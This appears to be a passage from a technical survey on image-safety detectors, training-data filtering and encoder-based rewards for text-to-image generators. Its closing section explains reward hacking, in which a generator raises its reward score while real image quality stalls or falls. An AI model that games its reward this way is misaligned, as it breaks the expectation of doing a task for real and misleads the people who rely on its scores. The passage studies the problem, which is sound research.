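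The clearest evidence on art and on images of women comes from detectors that don't use CLIP. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three convolutional networks, an older type of image model that learns only from labelled pictures. One was NudeNet, which researchers often pair with Q16 because Q16 doesn't cover nudity. The team tested the networks on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had removed, 3,173 nudes from WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit, and counted every artwork as safe.

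| Share flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary art removed from platforms | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| – of women | 8.3% | 35.0% | 7.7% |
| – of men | 5.5% | 35.7% | 4.5% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, made by the dating app Bumble, had the fewest false alarms on art but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It flags nudity less often in general and is no better than the other detectors at telling art from pornography.

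Two of the three networks flagged female nudes more often than male ones. The study didn't match the paintings for pose or explicitness, so such differences might explain some of the gap. Women appear in 93% of the 81 WikiArt works that all three networks flagged, partly because the collection has four times as many female nudes as male ones.

These networks have no connection to CLIP, so a similar gap in an encoder-based detector need not come from the encoder. It could also come from the training images or the labellers' ideas about what counts as sexual. Riccio and colleagues got better results on artistic nudity when they used CLIP to add text to the classification.

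Some false alarms come from CLIP's own associations. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the safety checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced the name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". The checker has no labelled training images that could have linked Trump with nudity. CLIP places pictures of him close to the checker's "NSFW" concept, probably because of the text that accompanies them on the web.

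Researchers still use the old detectors to grade image generators, with adjustments. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes raising NudeNet's threshold to 0.8 to offset its false alarms, and using Q16 only for content other than nudity. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports using a NudeNet threshold of 0.6. The two papers' shares of "unsafe" outputs are therefore not comparable.

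### Tagging, deletion and what remained

LAION ran its own detector and Q16 on LAION-5B but kept the flagged images. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted to encourage research on dataset cleaning and thought users should decide what to exclude for their own purposes. They also warned that the detectors would miss harmful images and flag harmless ones, and that removing the tagged images would not make the dataset safe enough for products. LAION did try to delete illegal content, also using CLIP embeddings to help find it.

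LAION's detector tagged about 3% of the images, or some 175 million, as unsafe. Because LAION tagged these images instead of deleting them, outsiders can check the detector's decisions and apply a stricter cutoff. However, each user has to do the filtering, and anyone who ignores the tags trains on the tagged images too.

DataComp's organisers chose deletion, but when Hong and colleagues audited the pool, they still found sexually explicit images that the detector had missed.

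In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel took links that LAION's own detector had scored as likely unsafe and checked them with PhotoDNA, a tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The real number was probably higher, because PhotoDNA can only match known images.

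The tags made this search practical, which supports LAION's policy, but the case also shows the limits of an encoder-based detector. The 3,226 suspected entries made up fewer than one in a million of the dataset's images. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless image in 1,000 would produce almost six million false alarms, and people can't lawfully or humanely be asked to look through them. Fingerprint matching produces very few false alarms, so it suits known illegal images far better, but it can't recognise new ones.

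LAION withdrew the dataset the same month. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford. One version also leaves out most of the other sexual content. LAION distributes links and captions, not pictures, so the new release did not affect copies people had already downloaded or generators they had already trained.

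### Training the same generator on more or less unsafe data

Removing unsafe training images should make a generator safer, but until recently nobody had measured by how much. Comparing existing generators can't isolate this effect, because they differ in many other ways. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the same generator repeatedly, changing only the data.

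The experiment started with 7.94 million AI-generated images with captions. LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. One version of the dataset left these out, and two others repeated them until they made up 5% and 9.6%. Each model trained on these datasets then produced 10,000 images. A tenth of the prompts were safe, and the rest were adversarial, meaning they were likely to produce unsafe images in one of nine categories. LlavaGuard then checked these images for unsafe content.

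| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe outputs, but only in response to adversarial prompts. With safe prompts, about 1% of outputs were judged unsafe regardless of the training data, and the judge's errors may account for all of them. Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share generators and pictures, so they reflect what some ordinary users ask for, not necessarily what attackers do.

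The effect also levels off. Friedrich and colleagues summarise it with a curve, in which *p* is the unsafe percentage of the training data and *q* the percentage of unsafe outputs:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\times\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

The curve approaches about 27% and reaches half of its total increase when 1.2% of the training images are unsafe. It describes only seven trained models and may not generalize, and it overestimates the measured result at 1.2% by more than one percentage point.

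Three other judges, including Stable Diffusion's safety checker, scored the same outputs. For the model trained on no unsafe images, the safety checker flagged 9.2% of outputs and ShieldGemma 2 flagged 19.3%. But every judge flagged a smaller share of outputs from that model than from the models trained on 1.2% and 5% unsafe images. This agreement matters because several of the researchers had also built LlavaGuard.

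Across training runs with different random starting points, the averages were 17.7% for clean data and 21.8% for the original mix. The difference is real, but individual runs on clean data ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, so a gap of two or three points between single runs is weak evidence of a difference.

### Proportion against number

A dataset with a higher share of unsafe images usually has more of them too. To separate the effects of share and number, Friedrich and colleagues put the full dataset's 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million, where they made up 9.6%. Unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, almost exactly the rate for the large dataset with a 9.6% share. A random million images with the original 1.2% share contained only 12,000 unsafe images but gave 21.5% unsafe outputs, close to the full dataset's 20.6%.

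Every model trained for the same number of steps, so each unsafe image in the smaller dataset came up about eight times as often, and this repetition could have caused the increase. To check, the team trained a model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long, which doubled its exposure to them. The rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. This supports the proportion of unsafe images as the explanation, though the evidence is a single run.

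For a developer, the percentage left after filtering is therefore what matters, at least above a million images. The pattern did not hold at 100,000 images, where a 1.2% share gave 23.5%.

### The floor that filtering did not remove

Most surprisingly, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe even from a model whose training data contained nothing that LlavaGuard considered unsafe. To test whether LlavaGuard had missed many unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four judges rated safe, which removed another 14.7% of the data, and trained again. Unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. Most of the extra removals came from one strict judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3. At least two of the three other judges had flagged only 1% of the images in the original clean set.

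The use of AI-generated training images did not explain why unsafe outputs persisted after filtering, either. A model trained on 1.5 million real web images filtered with LlavaGuard still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can combine safe elements into unsafe images. For example, a model that has learned what knives, people and red liquid look like may be able to depict a stabbing without any pictures of stabbings in its training data.

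Some of the floor may instead come from errors by the judge, LlavaGuard. A quarter of the way through training, the model trained on clean data had an unsafe rate of 33.5%, twice its final rate, even though it had seen no more unsafe images by then than at the end. LlavaGuard seems to flag half-formed images as unsafe, and the team noticed the same thing when one of their later models began to produce visual artefacts. The low unsafe rate on safe prompts shows that the finished models don't cause such errors everywhere, but LlavaGuard might still mistake distorted bodies for injuries in images generated from violent prompts.

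The generator's text encoder, which reads the prompt, also makes a difference. The standard model used T5-Gemma. The floor was 14.7% with CLIP's text encoder and 9.6% with Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers trained further to remove unsafe concepts from its embeddings. Here Safe-CLIP changes what the generator receives when a prompt asks for something unsafe, rather than acting as a detector.

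### What happened after fine-tuning

After a generator's main training, developers usually fine-tune it on a small set of attractive pictures before release. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 images that all four judges rated safe, and every model became less safe. The rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on clean data, and from 26.4% to 32.2% for the one trained on data containing 9.6% unsafe images. Clean data still helped, but the gap between the two models shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

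Safe-CLIP didn't prevent the rise. In a shorter comparison, the rate rose from 9.2% to 18.6% with Safe-CLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% with T5-Gemma. The team suggests that fine-tuning for beauty makes pictures more realistic, and that a judge recognises unsafe content more easily in realistic pictures. This is plausible but untested, and the high rates for half-trained models count somewhat against it. Whatever the cause, a developer who measures safety only before fine-tuning will overestimate how safe the final model is.

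### How much a better detector could achieve

For a dataset like this one, where 1.2% of the images are unsafe, removing every image that LlavaGuard flags cuts unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%, or by about a fifth. Keeping only the images that all four judges consider safe cuts them by about a third, but discards many more images. A perfect detector would probably achieve a reduction between these two. It would not lower image quality by standard measures, since these stayed about the same with and without filtering.

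Replacing a mediocre detector with a good one is still worthwhile. The model trained with 0.6% unsafe images represents a filter that catches only half of the unsafe images. On a shared set of 4,000 prompts, its rate of unsafe outputs was 18.4%, compared with 20.0% without filtering and 15.6% with all the flagged images removed. Removing the first half therefore lowered the rate by 1.6 points, and removing the rest lowered it by another 2.8. Weak detectors presumably miss the images in that second half.

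The benefit of filtering training data also depends on the category of unsafe content. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise in unsafe outputs between clean data and the original mix. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. For hate and self-harm, the amount of unsafe training data had no clear effect. These are also among the categories where UnsafeBench found detectors weakest. Better detection of hateful images may therefore do little to make a generator's outputs safer if developers use it only to clean the training data.

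Measures other than data filtering can reduce unsafe outputs as much as a better filter. Switching to Safe-CLIP without removing any training images lowered the rate of unsafe outputs to 13.0%, compared with 13.6% for the four-judge filter. Combining Safe-CLIP with LlavaGuard's filter lowered it to 9.6%.

Improving a detector can help more when it screens finished images than when it filters training data. It can catch an unsafe image whether it came from unsafe training data, a combination of safe parts or fine-tuning. If 16.6% of outputs are unsafe and the detector catches nine in ten of them, fewer than 2% of all outputs are unsafe images that get through. However, users see the detector's mistakes directly, as with the swimsuit pictures, and it works only where the operator keeps it switched on. Friedrich and colleagues regard this last limitation as the main reason to also clean the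 training data of openly released generators.

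## Turning encoder scores into rewards for image generators

Developers can also use encoder scores as rewards to steer a generator towards better images. The simplest reward for a text-to-image model is CLIP's similarity score. Most later rewards combine a similar encoder with human preference data, and newer ones replace the encoder with a vision-language model that judges the images.

### CLIPScore

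The best-known version of the plain score was designed to grade captions, not images. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to evaluate machine-written captions without collecting human-written ones for comparison. For an image embedding **v** and a caption embedding **c**, they defined

$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}) = 2.5\times\max\big(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\,0\big)$$

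CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 only to make the number easier to read. In the team's tests, cosines from ViT-B/32 ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so scores range from about 0 to 1. The dog caption in the first section, with a cosine of 0.26, would score 0.65. The team never saw a negative cosine, so the floor at zero hardly matters, and in practice CLIPScore ranks images in the same order as the raw cosine.

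CLIPScore worked well for scoring captions. On a set of photo captions that people had graded from 1 to 4, its rank correlation with the grades was 0.51, compared with 0.45 for SPICE, a standard measure that needs human-written captions for reference. When one of two captions had a single wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore gave the correct one a higher score 87.2% of the time.

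For an image generator, developers keep the text fixed and compare images, rather than comparing texts for a fixed image. Prompts often specify the number, color and relative position of objects, and a test that swaps nouns doesn't cover any of these.

### Word order, counting and relations

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can match two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", across 400 examples. A model passes the text test if it picks the right caption for each image, the image test if it picks the right image for each caption, and the group test if it passes both.

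| Share of examples passed | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random scores | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

The image test is the closest to what a reward model does, and CLIP does much worse on it than random scores would. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Cosine | Picture of plants around a bulb | Picture of a bulb around plants |
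|---|---|---|
| "Some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| "A lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Each picture scores higher with its own caption, so the model passes the text test, but both captions score higher with the first picture, so it fails the image test. The two captions contain the same words and have nearly the same embedding, so the ranking depends on the general look of the pictures. A generator rewarded with these scores would learn to put plants around the bulb whichever prompt it received.

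Winoground is small, and some of its examples also require common sense or an eye for tiny details. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ARO, a much larger test with more than 50,000 cases. Given a picture and a pair of captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", CLIP chose the right one 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It matched properties with the right objects 62% of the time. Given a COCO caption and four scrambled versions of it, CLIP picked the original 46% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.

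The same study suggests a cause. Most models matched captions with images almost as well after the words in every caption were shuffled. Even a large training batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can reach a low contrastive loss while mostly ignoring word order.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning CLIP with word-swapped captions as extra wrong answers. Their model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations and 86% on scrambled COCO captions. These gains are hard to interpret because a text model can do well on the same two tests without seeing the pictures. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) reports that one scored 86% and 99%, since a caption like "the grass is eating the horse" is implausible for any picture. NegCLIP may have partly learned which sentences sound normal. That wouldn't help a reward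 model, which compares different images for the same prompt.

Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, closed this loophole with 1,776 pairs of AI-generated images that differ by a single edit. They scored 22 encoders by Winoground's group rule. NegCLIP passed 7.0% of the pairs, compared with 4.4% for the original CLIP of the same size. Newer encoders did better than CLIP, but even the best, a large SigLIP 2, passed 13.9% (15.2% on Winoground), below the 16.7% expected from random scores.

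The colour edits show that an embedding often records that a picture contains something red but not which object is red. When the edit changed the colour of one object, encoders passed between 17% and 52% of the pairs. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders passed 5.8% or fewer. The encoders also did badly on most edits to counts, positions and actions.

Further training can help a little. In *Beyond Image-Text Pairs* (2026), training a SigLIP model to match changes in images with changes in text raised its Winoground group score from 3.75% to 7.25%. Delisle and Perona measured 12.2% for a SigLIP model of the same name without this training, so it isn't safe to compare results from different papers directly.

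### Training a scorer on human choices

Plain similarity is also a limited reward because a blurred or ugly picture can still match its prompt. Preference models are meant to capture both match and appearance. People choose their favorite from two or more images made from the same prompt, and training then adjusts the model to score that image higher.

The usual method assumes that the chance of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores, a rule known as the Bradley-Terry model. If *s*(*c*, *x*) is the score of image *x* for prompt *c*, the predicted probability that people prefer image *x*₁ to *x*₂ is

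$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{e^{s(c,x_1)}}{e^{s(c,x_1)}+e^{s(c,x_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(c,x_1)-s(c,x_2))}}$$

and when a person has chosen *x*₁, the loss is

$$L = -\log P(x_1 \succ x_2)$$

This is the image half of CLIP's contrastive loss, computed over only two images. In a scorer based on CLIP, *s* is the cosine multiplied by the factor *t* from the first section. If *t* is 100 and the two images have cosines of 0.22 and 0.21, their scores are 22 and 21, and the model gives the first image a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first image and 1.31 if they chose the second, in which case training changes the scores more.

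As with CLIP, adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the training loss. Training compares images only within a prompt, so a portrait that scores 22 isn't necessarily better than a landscape that scores 21. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, tried adding images from other prompts as extra wrong answers, which is closer to CLIP's original training, but accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 70.5% to 65.2%.

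### PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward

Three preference models from 2023 became standard: PickScore (Kirstain et al.), HPSv2 (Wu, Hao et al., *Human Preference Score v2*) and ImageReward (Xu, Liu et al., *ImageReward*). HPSv2 succeeded a smaller model trained on about 25,000 choices by Discord users.

| | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | CLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | BLIP |
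| Comparisons | 583,747 for training | 798,090 in all | 136,892 in all |
| Raters | 4,375 users of a free web app | 57 paid contractors | Staff recruited through a data-labelling company |
| Task | Choose between two images for their own prompt, or call a tie | Rank images, weighing match to the prompt against image quality | Rate match, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank the images |

ImageReward is built on BLIP, a model for both understanding and captioning images. It combines the features of the prompt and the image through cross-attention, which lets each word draw on information from different parts of the picture, and a small network turns the combined features into a score. Later papers often group ImageReward with CLIP-based rewards, but it differs from plain contrastive encoders such as PickScore and HPSv2, which compress the prompt and the image separately and compare them only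 at the end. In Xu and colleagues' tests, BLIP predicted human choices slightly better than CLIP when trained on the same data, with 65.1% accuracy against 63.0%. Using BLIP doesn't solve the problem of composition, however. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that BLIP was good at matching properties with objects (88%) but close to chance on verbs such as "eating".

The numbers of comparisons are less different than they look, because HPSv2's 645,090 training comparisons come from 107,515 rankings. In each ranking, one person put four images in order, which counts as six pairs. PickScore's users made each choice separately. They had also written the prompts, so they knew what they wanted, whereas HPSv2's paid raters had to infer it from the prompt.

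Wu and colleagues took prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, and had ChatGPT remove the style words. About 15% of the original prompts named Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist. The cleaned prompts were easier for raters to follow but less like what many users type.

These are the published accuracies on each dataset's test set. "One person" means a rater who did not write the prompt. In Pick-a-Pic, that rater is compared with the user who wrote it, and in the other two datasets, with another rater.

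| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic | HPSv2's dataset | ImageReward's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 56.8% | 50% | 50% |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | 56.8% | 76.8% | 57.4% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 60.8% | 65.1% | 57.1% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 79.8% | 62.9% |
| HPSv2 | – | 83.3% | 65.7% |
| One person | 68.0% | 78.1% | 65.3% |

(Guessing does better than 50% on Pick-a-Pic because ties earn half a point.)

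The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, yet it beats ImageReward on HPSv2's dataset. The images there come from nine generators of very uneven quality, so raters could often choose the better-looking picture without thinking much about the prompt. On Pick-a-Pic, where the generators were more alike, the predictor did no better than guessing. High agreement with people on one dataset may therefore be weak evidence that a reward can detect a mismatch with the prompt.

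Kirstain et al. call PickScore's accuracy "superhuman", but their human experts were friends and colleagues judging other people's prompts. The test had only 500 examples, so chance could also account for PickScore's 2.5-point lead over the experts. HPSv2's accuracy of 83.3% is probably slightly too high, because Wu et al. chose its training settings using the same test set on which they measured that accuracy.

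Agreement with people also varies when these models rank whole generators. ImageReward ranked six generators in the same order as Xu and colleagues' human raters. On Pick-a-Pic's 45 combinations of generators and settings, however, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with ratings based on users' choices, compared with 0.79 for PickScore and 0.31 for CLIP.

### Choosing images or noise without retraining

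A developer can use a reward without changing the generator at all. The simplest way is to make *n* images for a prompt *c* and keep the one with the highest reward *r*:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n} r(x_i, c)$$

Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, using five random starting points and 20 phrasings of the prompt, then used PickScore to select the best one. People preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP's for 71.3% of the prompts, to the aesthetic predictor's for 85.1%, and to a single image from the unaltered prompt for 71.4%. Generating 100 images to keep one takes 100 times as much computation. Because the method only chooses among images the generator already makes, a bad reward can do only limited harm.

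Reward-based Noise Optimization (ReNO), a method from 2024, searches more efficiently. It adjusts the random starting noise *z* and leaves the generator *G* alone:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_{z}\big[\,r(G(z,c),c) - \lambda K(z)\,\big]$$

The gradient ∇ is the direction of change that raises the bracketed quantity fastest, and *η* sets the size of each update. The penalty *K* grows as the noise becomes less like the random noise the generator was trained on. ReNO uses generators that make an image in a single step, because computing the gradient through dozens of steps would be slow. The search starts over for every image.

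### Backpropagation through the reward

Training the generator itself avoids paying this cost for every image. An encoder-based reward is a chain of differentiable calculations, so a program can work backwards from the score to the pixels, and from the pixels to the generator's parameters *θ*. This is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. The basic update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\, r\big(x_0(\theta,c),\,c\big)$$

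where *x*₀ is the finished image. The difficulty is that a diffusion model produces *x*₀ over many steps, and backpropagating through all of them takes a great deal of memory.

Xu and colleagues' method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), backpropagates through only one step. They noticed that ImageReward could not tell good generations from bad ones during the first 15 of 40 denoising steps, but generally could after step 30. ReFL works as follows:

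1. The program picks a prompt and a random step between 30 and 40.
2. The generator removes noise up to that step without keeping the information needed for gradients.
3. It takes one more step with gradients switched on and predicts the finished image from there.
4. The reward model scores the prediction, and the program updates the generator to raise the score.

ReFL picks the denoising step at random because always using the last step made training unstable. It also alternates reward updates with ordinary training on image-text pairs, to keep the generator from fitting the reward too closely.

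DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), also from 2023, backpropagates from the finished image through the whole denoising process or only its last few steps. Both methods learn quickly because the gradient gives the change to each pixel that would raise the score fastest, but a person may not see the result as an improvement.

### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, not its gradient. The generator makes images, and the program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Xu and colleagues had argued that the methods used for language models don't carry over to diffusion models, which can't easily compute the probability of a finished image. DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization) avoids the problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Every step draws the next, slightly cleaner image *x*ₜ₋₁ from a probability distribution that the network defines,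 so its probability is easy to compute. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\; r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_{\theta}\log p_{\theta}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

Moving in the direction of the sum makes every step toward this image more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. The program usually subtracts an average reward first, so that images scoring below average become less likely.

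DPOK, another method from 2023, adds a penalty for moving away from the original generator. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write this kind of objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*_KL measures how far the tuned generator's distribution has moved from the original *p*_ref. At the optimum, an image's probability is proportional to

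$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

In this formula, a smaller *β* magnifies differences in reward. Suppose the original generator was equally likely to make two images whose rewards differ by 0.1. If *β* is 0.1, the tuned generator makes the higher-scoring image e¹, or about 2.7, times as often as the other. If *β* is 0.01, it does so e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as often. With a weak penalty, a tiny error in the reward can therefore determine almost every image the generator makes. A strong penalty limits this, but as He and colleagues point out, it also slows learning and keeps the generator close to the original model, which the developer wanted to improve.

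### Group-relative methods for flow models

Many newer image generators are flow models, which normally turn noise into an image with no randomness after the starting noise is set. A policy gradient therefore has no step probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, add a little randomness to each step during training so they can apply Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method first developed for language models.

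For each prompt, the generator makes a group of *G* images. The program converts their rewards into advantages, which measure how far each image is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

It then adjusts the generator to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

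*T* is the number of denoising steps, and *ρ* is the probability of a step under the updated generator divided by its probability under the generator that made the image. Clipping removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a small fraction *ε* in one update.

Suppose four images score 0.27, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.32. The mean is 0.29 and the standard deviation is about 0.019, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If the scores were ten times closer together, at 0.287, 0.288, 0.289 and 0.292, the advantages would be the same. Encoder scores fall in a narrow band, so it is convenient that the developer doesn't have to rescale them. But when four images are about equally good, the method magnifies meaningless differences between their scores into a full-strength training signal.

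### From encoders to vision-language judges

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the rewards that published training methods use. Encoder-based scorers appear in all of these:

| Method | Rewards |
|---|---|
| DDPO | LAION's aesthetic predictor; in other runs, how closely a machine-written caption of the image matches the prompt |
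| Flow-GRPO | PickScore; GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2; CLIP |
| T2I-R1 | HPS; an object detector; a question-answering model; a fine-tuned judge |
| AR-GRPO | HPSv2.1; CLIP; an image-quality model; the judge Qwen2.5-VL |

These are research methods and may not match what companies use for their commercial generators. They commonly use an encoder to score general appeal and a detector or judge to check the details of the prompt. Reinforcement learning makes these rewards easy to combine because it does not need a usable gradient from them, so an object detector's count or a judge's written answer can serve as a reward.

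Vision-language judges produce a score in several ways. UnifiedReward, an open model, analyses the image and writes out a rating. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. LLaVA-Reward, from *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), feeds the model's internal representation of the prompt and image to a small head trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, without generating any text. *HPSv3* (2025) also moves the HPS series from CLIP to a vision-language model.

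Zhou and colleagues compared LLaVA-Reward with older scorers on MJ-Bench, which tests whether a scorer prefers the better of two images. These are the accuracies with ties left out:

| Scorer | Match to prompt | Visual defects | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 59.5% | 68.4% | 33.3% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 89.6% | 42.2% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 81.8% | 38.7% |
| HPSv2.1 | 70.1% | 93.5% | 41.3% |
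| LLaVA-Reward (larger version) | 67.5% | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 98.7% | 100% |

The judges score much higher than the older preference models on safety, which those models were not mainly trained to assess. HPSv2.1 does surprisingly well on the other two tests, but when ties count, its accuracy on prompt matching drops to 47.3%, while LLaVA-Reward stays at 67.5%.

Ties also matter in training, because images with identical scores give a group-relative method no signal about which is better. Hong, Kao and colleagues tested scorers on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing a visible defect such as a distorted object. UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in 92 pairs and picked the clean image in 86 of the other 110, or 78%. ImageReward was right in 68% of the pairs it didn't tie, and HPS in 53%. A judge with coarse ratings can thus be more accurate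 on the pairs it separates but leave many pairs tied.

A vision-language model isn't always better at composition either. In Delisle and Perona's test on 200 of the CompoSET pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, about three times the best encoder's rate on the full set, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 12.0% and 13.0%. The models answered questions about which caption or image fitted better, so their results aren't strictly comparable with results based on cosine similarity. By late 2026 these were no longer the strongest models available, and newer ones may well do better.

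Judges also need more computation. LLaVA-Reward has 4.2 or 8.2 billion parameters, depending on the version, compared with 986 million for PickScore and 478 million for ImageReward, although parameter counts are only a rough guide to running time. A judge that returns a number in one pass may still add relatively little computation to training, because the generator needs dozens of passes to make each image. A judge that writes an explanation must run again for every word or part of a word. Zhou and colleagues consider judges with long, detailed instructions impractical for reinforcement learning.

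Encoder-based scorers remain in use alongside newer rewards partly because they need little compute. He and colleagues, for example, used the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward to check whether a main reward's scores looked suspiciously high, since both are small enough to add almost no compute to training.

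## How image generators exploit encoder-based rewards

A generator trained on a reward can learn to raise its score while the image quality that the score is meant to measure stays flat or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. High scores tend to go with good images early in training, but the generator later moves towards kinds of image that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

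He and colleagues use a stricter definition. Let *R* be an image's true quality, *π*_ref the original generator and *π* a generator that earns the highest possible average reward. The reward is hackable if, for some such *π*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R]$$

Maximising the reward can make the images worse than they were before training. Nobody can compute *R*, so researchers use people's judgements or other scorers instead, and their findings depend heavily on how well these approximate *R*.

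### Why a search for high scores finds errors

Suppose an image's score is its true quality plus an error. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates 100 images and keeps the one with the highest score.

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The score's own standard deviation is √2, so the winner scores about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so each supplies half of that:

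$$\frac{2.51\times\sqrt{2}}{2}\approx 1.77$$

The highest-scoring image is about 1.8 standard deviations better than the average image, and the scorer overrates it by the same amount. A perfect scorer would have found an image 2.5 standard deviations better than average. If the scorer's errors are three times as spread out as quality, the highest-scoring image is only 0.8 standard deviations better than average, and the scorer overrates it by 7.1.

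Quality still rises in both cases, however many images the developer makes, so neither is hacking in the strict sense. For quality to fall, the largest errors have to favour bad images. Suppose that one image in 1,000 has a flaw that puts it 5 standard deviations below average quality but always earns the top score, and that the rest behave as in the first example:

| Images to choose from | Chance that a flawed image wins | Average quality of the winner |
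|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.3 |

A search for high-scoring images usually finds a flaw in the scorer only when the search is extensive. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, show a similar effect with real scorers. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1 make 16, 64 or 256 images per prompt and kept the top-scoring one. When they scored the images with BLIP-2, a general image-text model, the chosen images got worse as the number of candidates grew. Some images chosen with CLIP became less realistic, and some chosen with ImageReward showed objects only partly in view.

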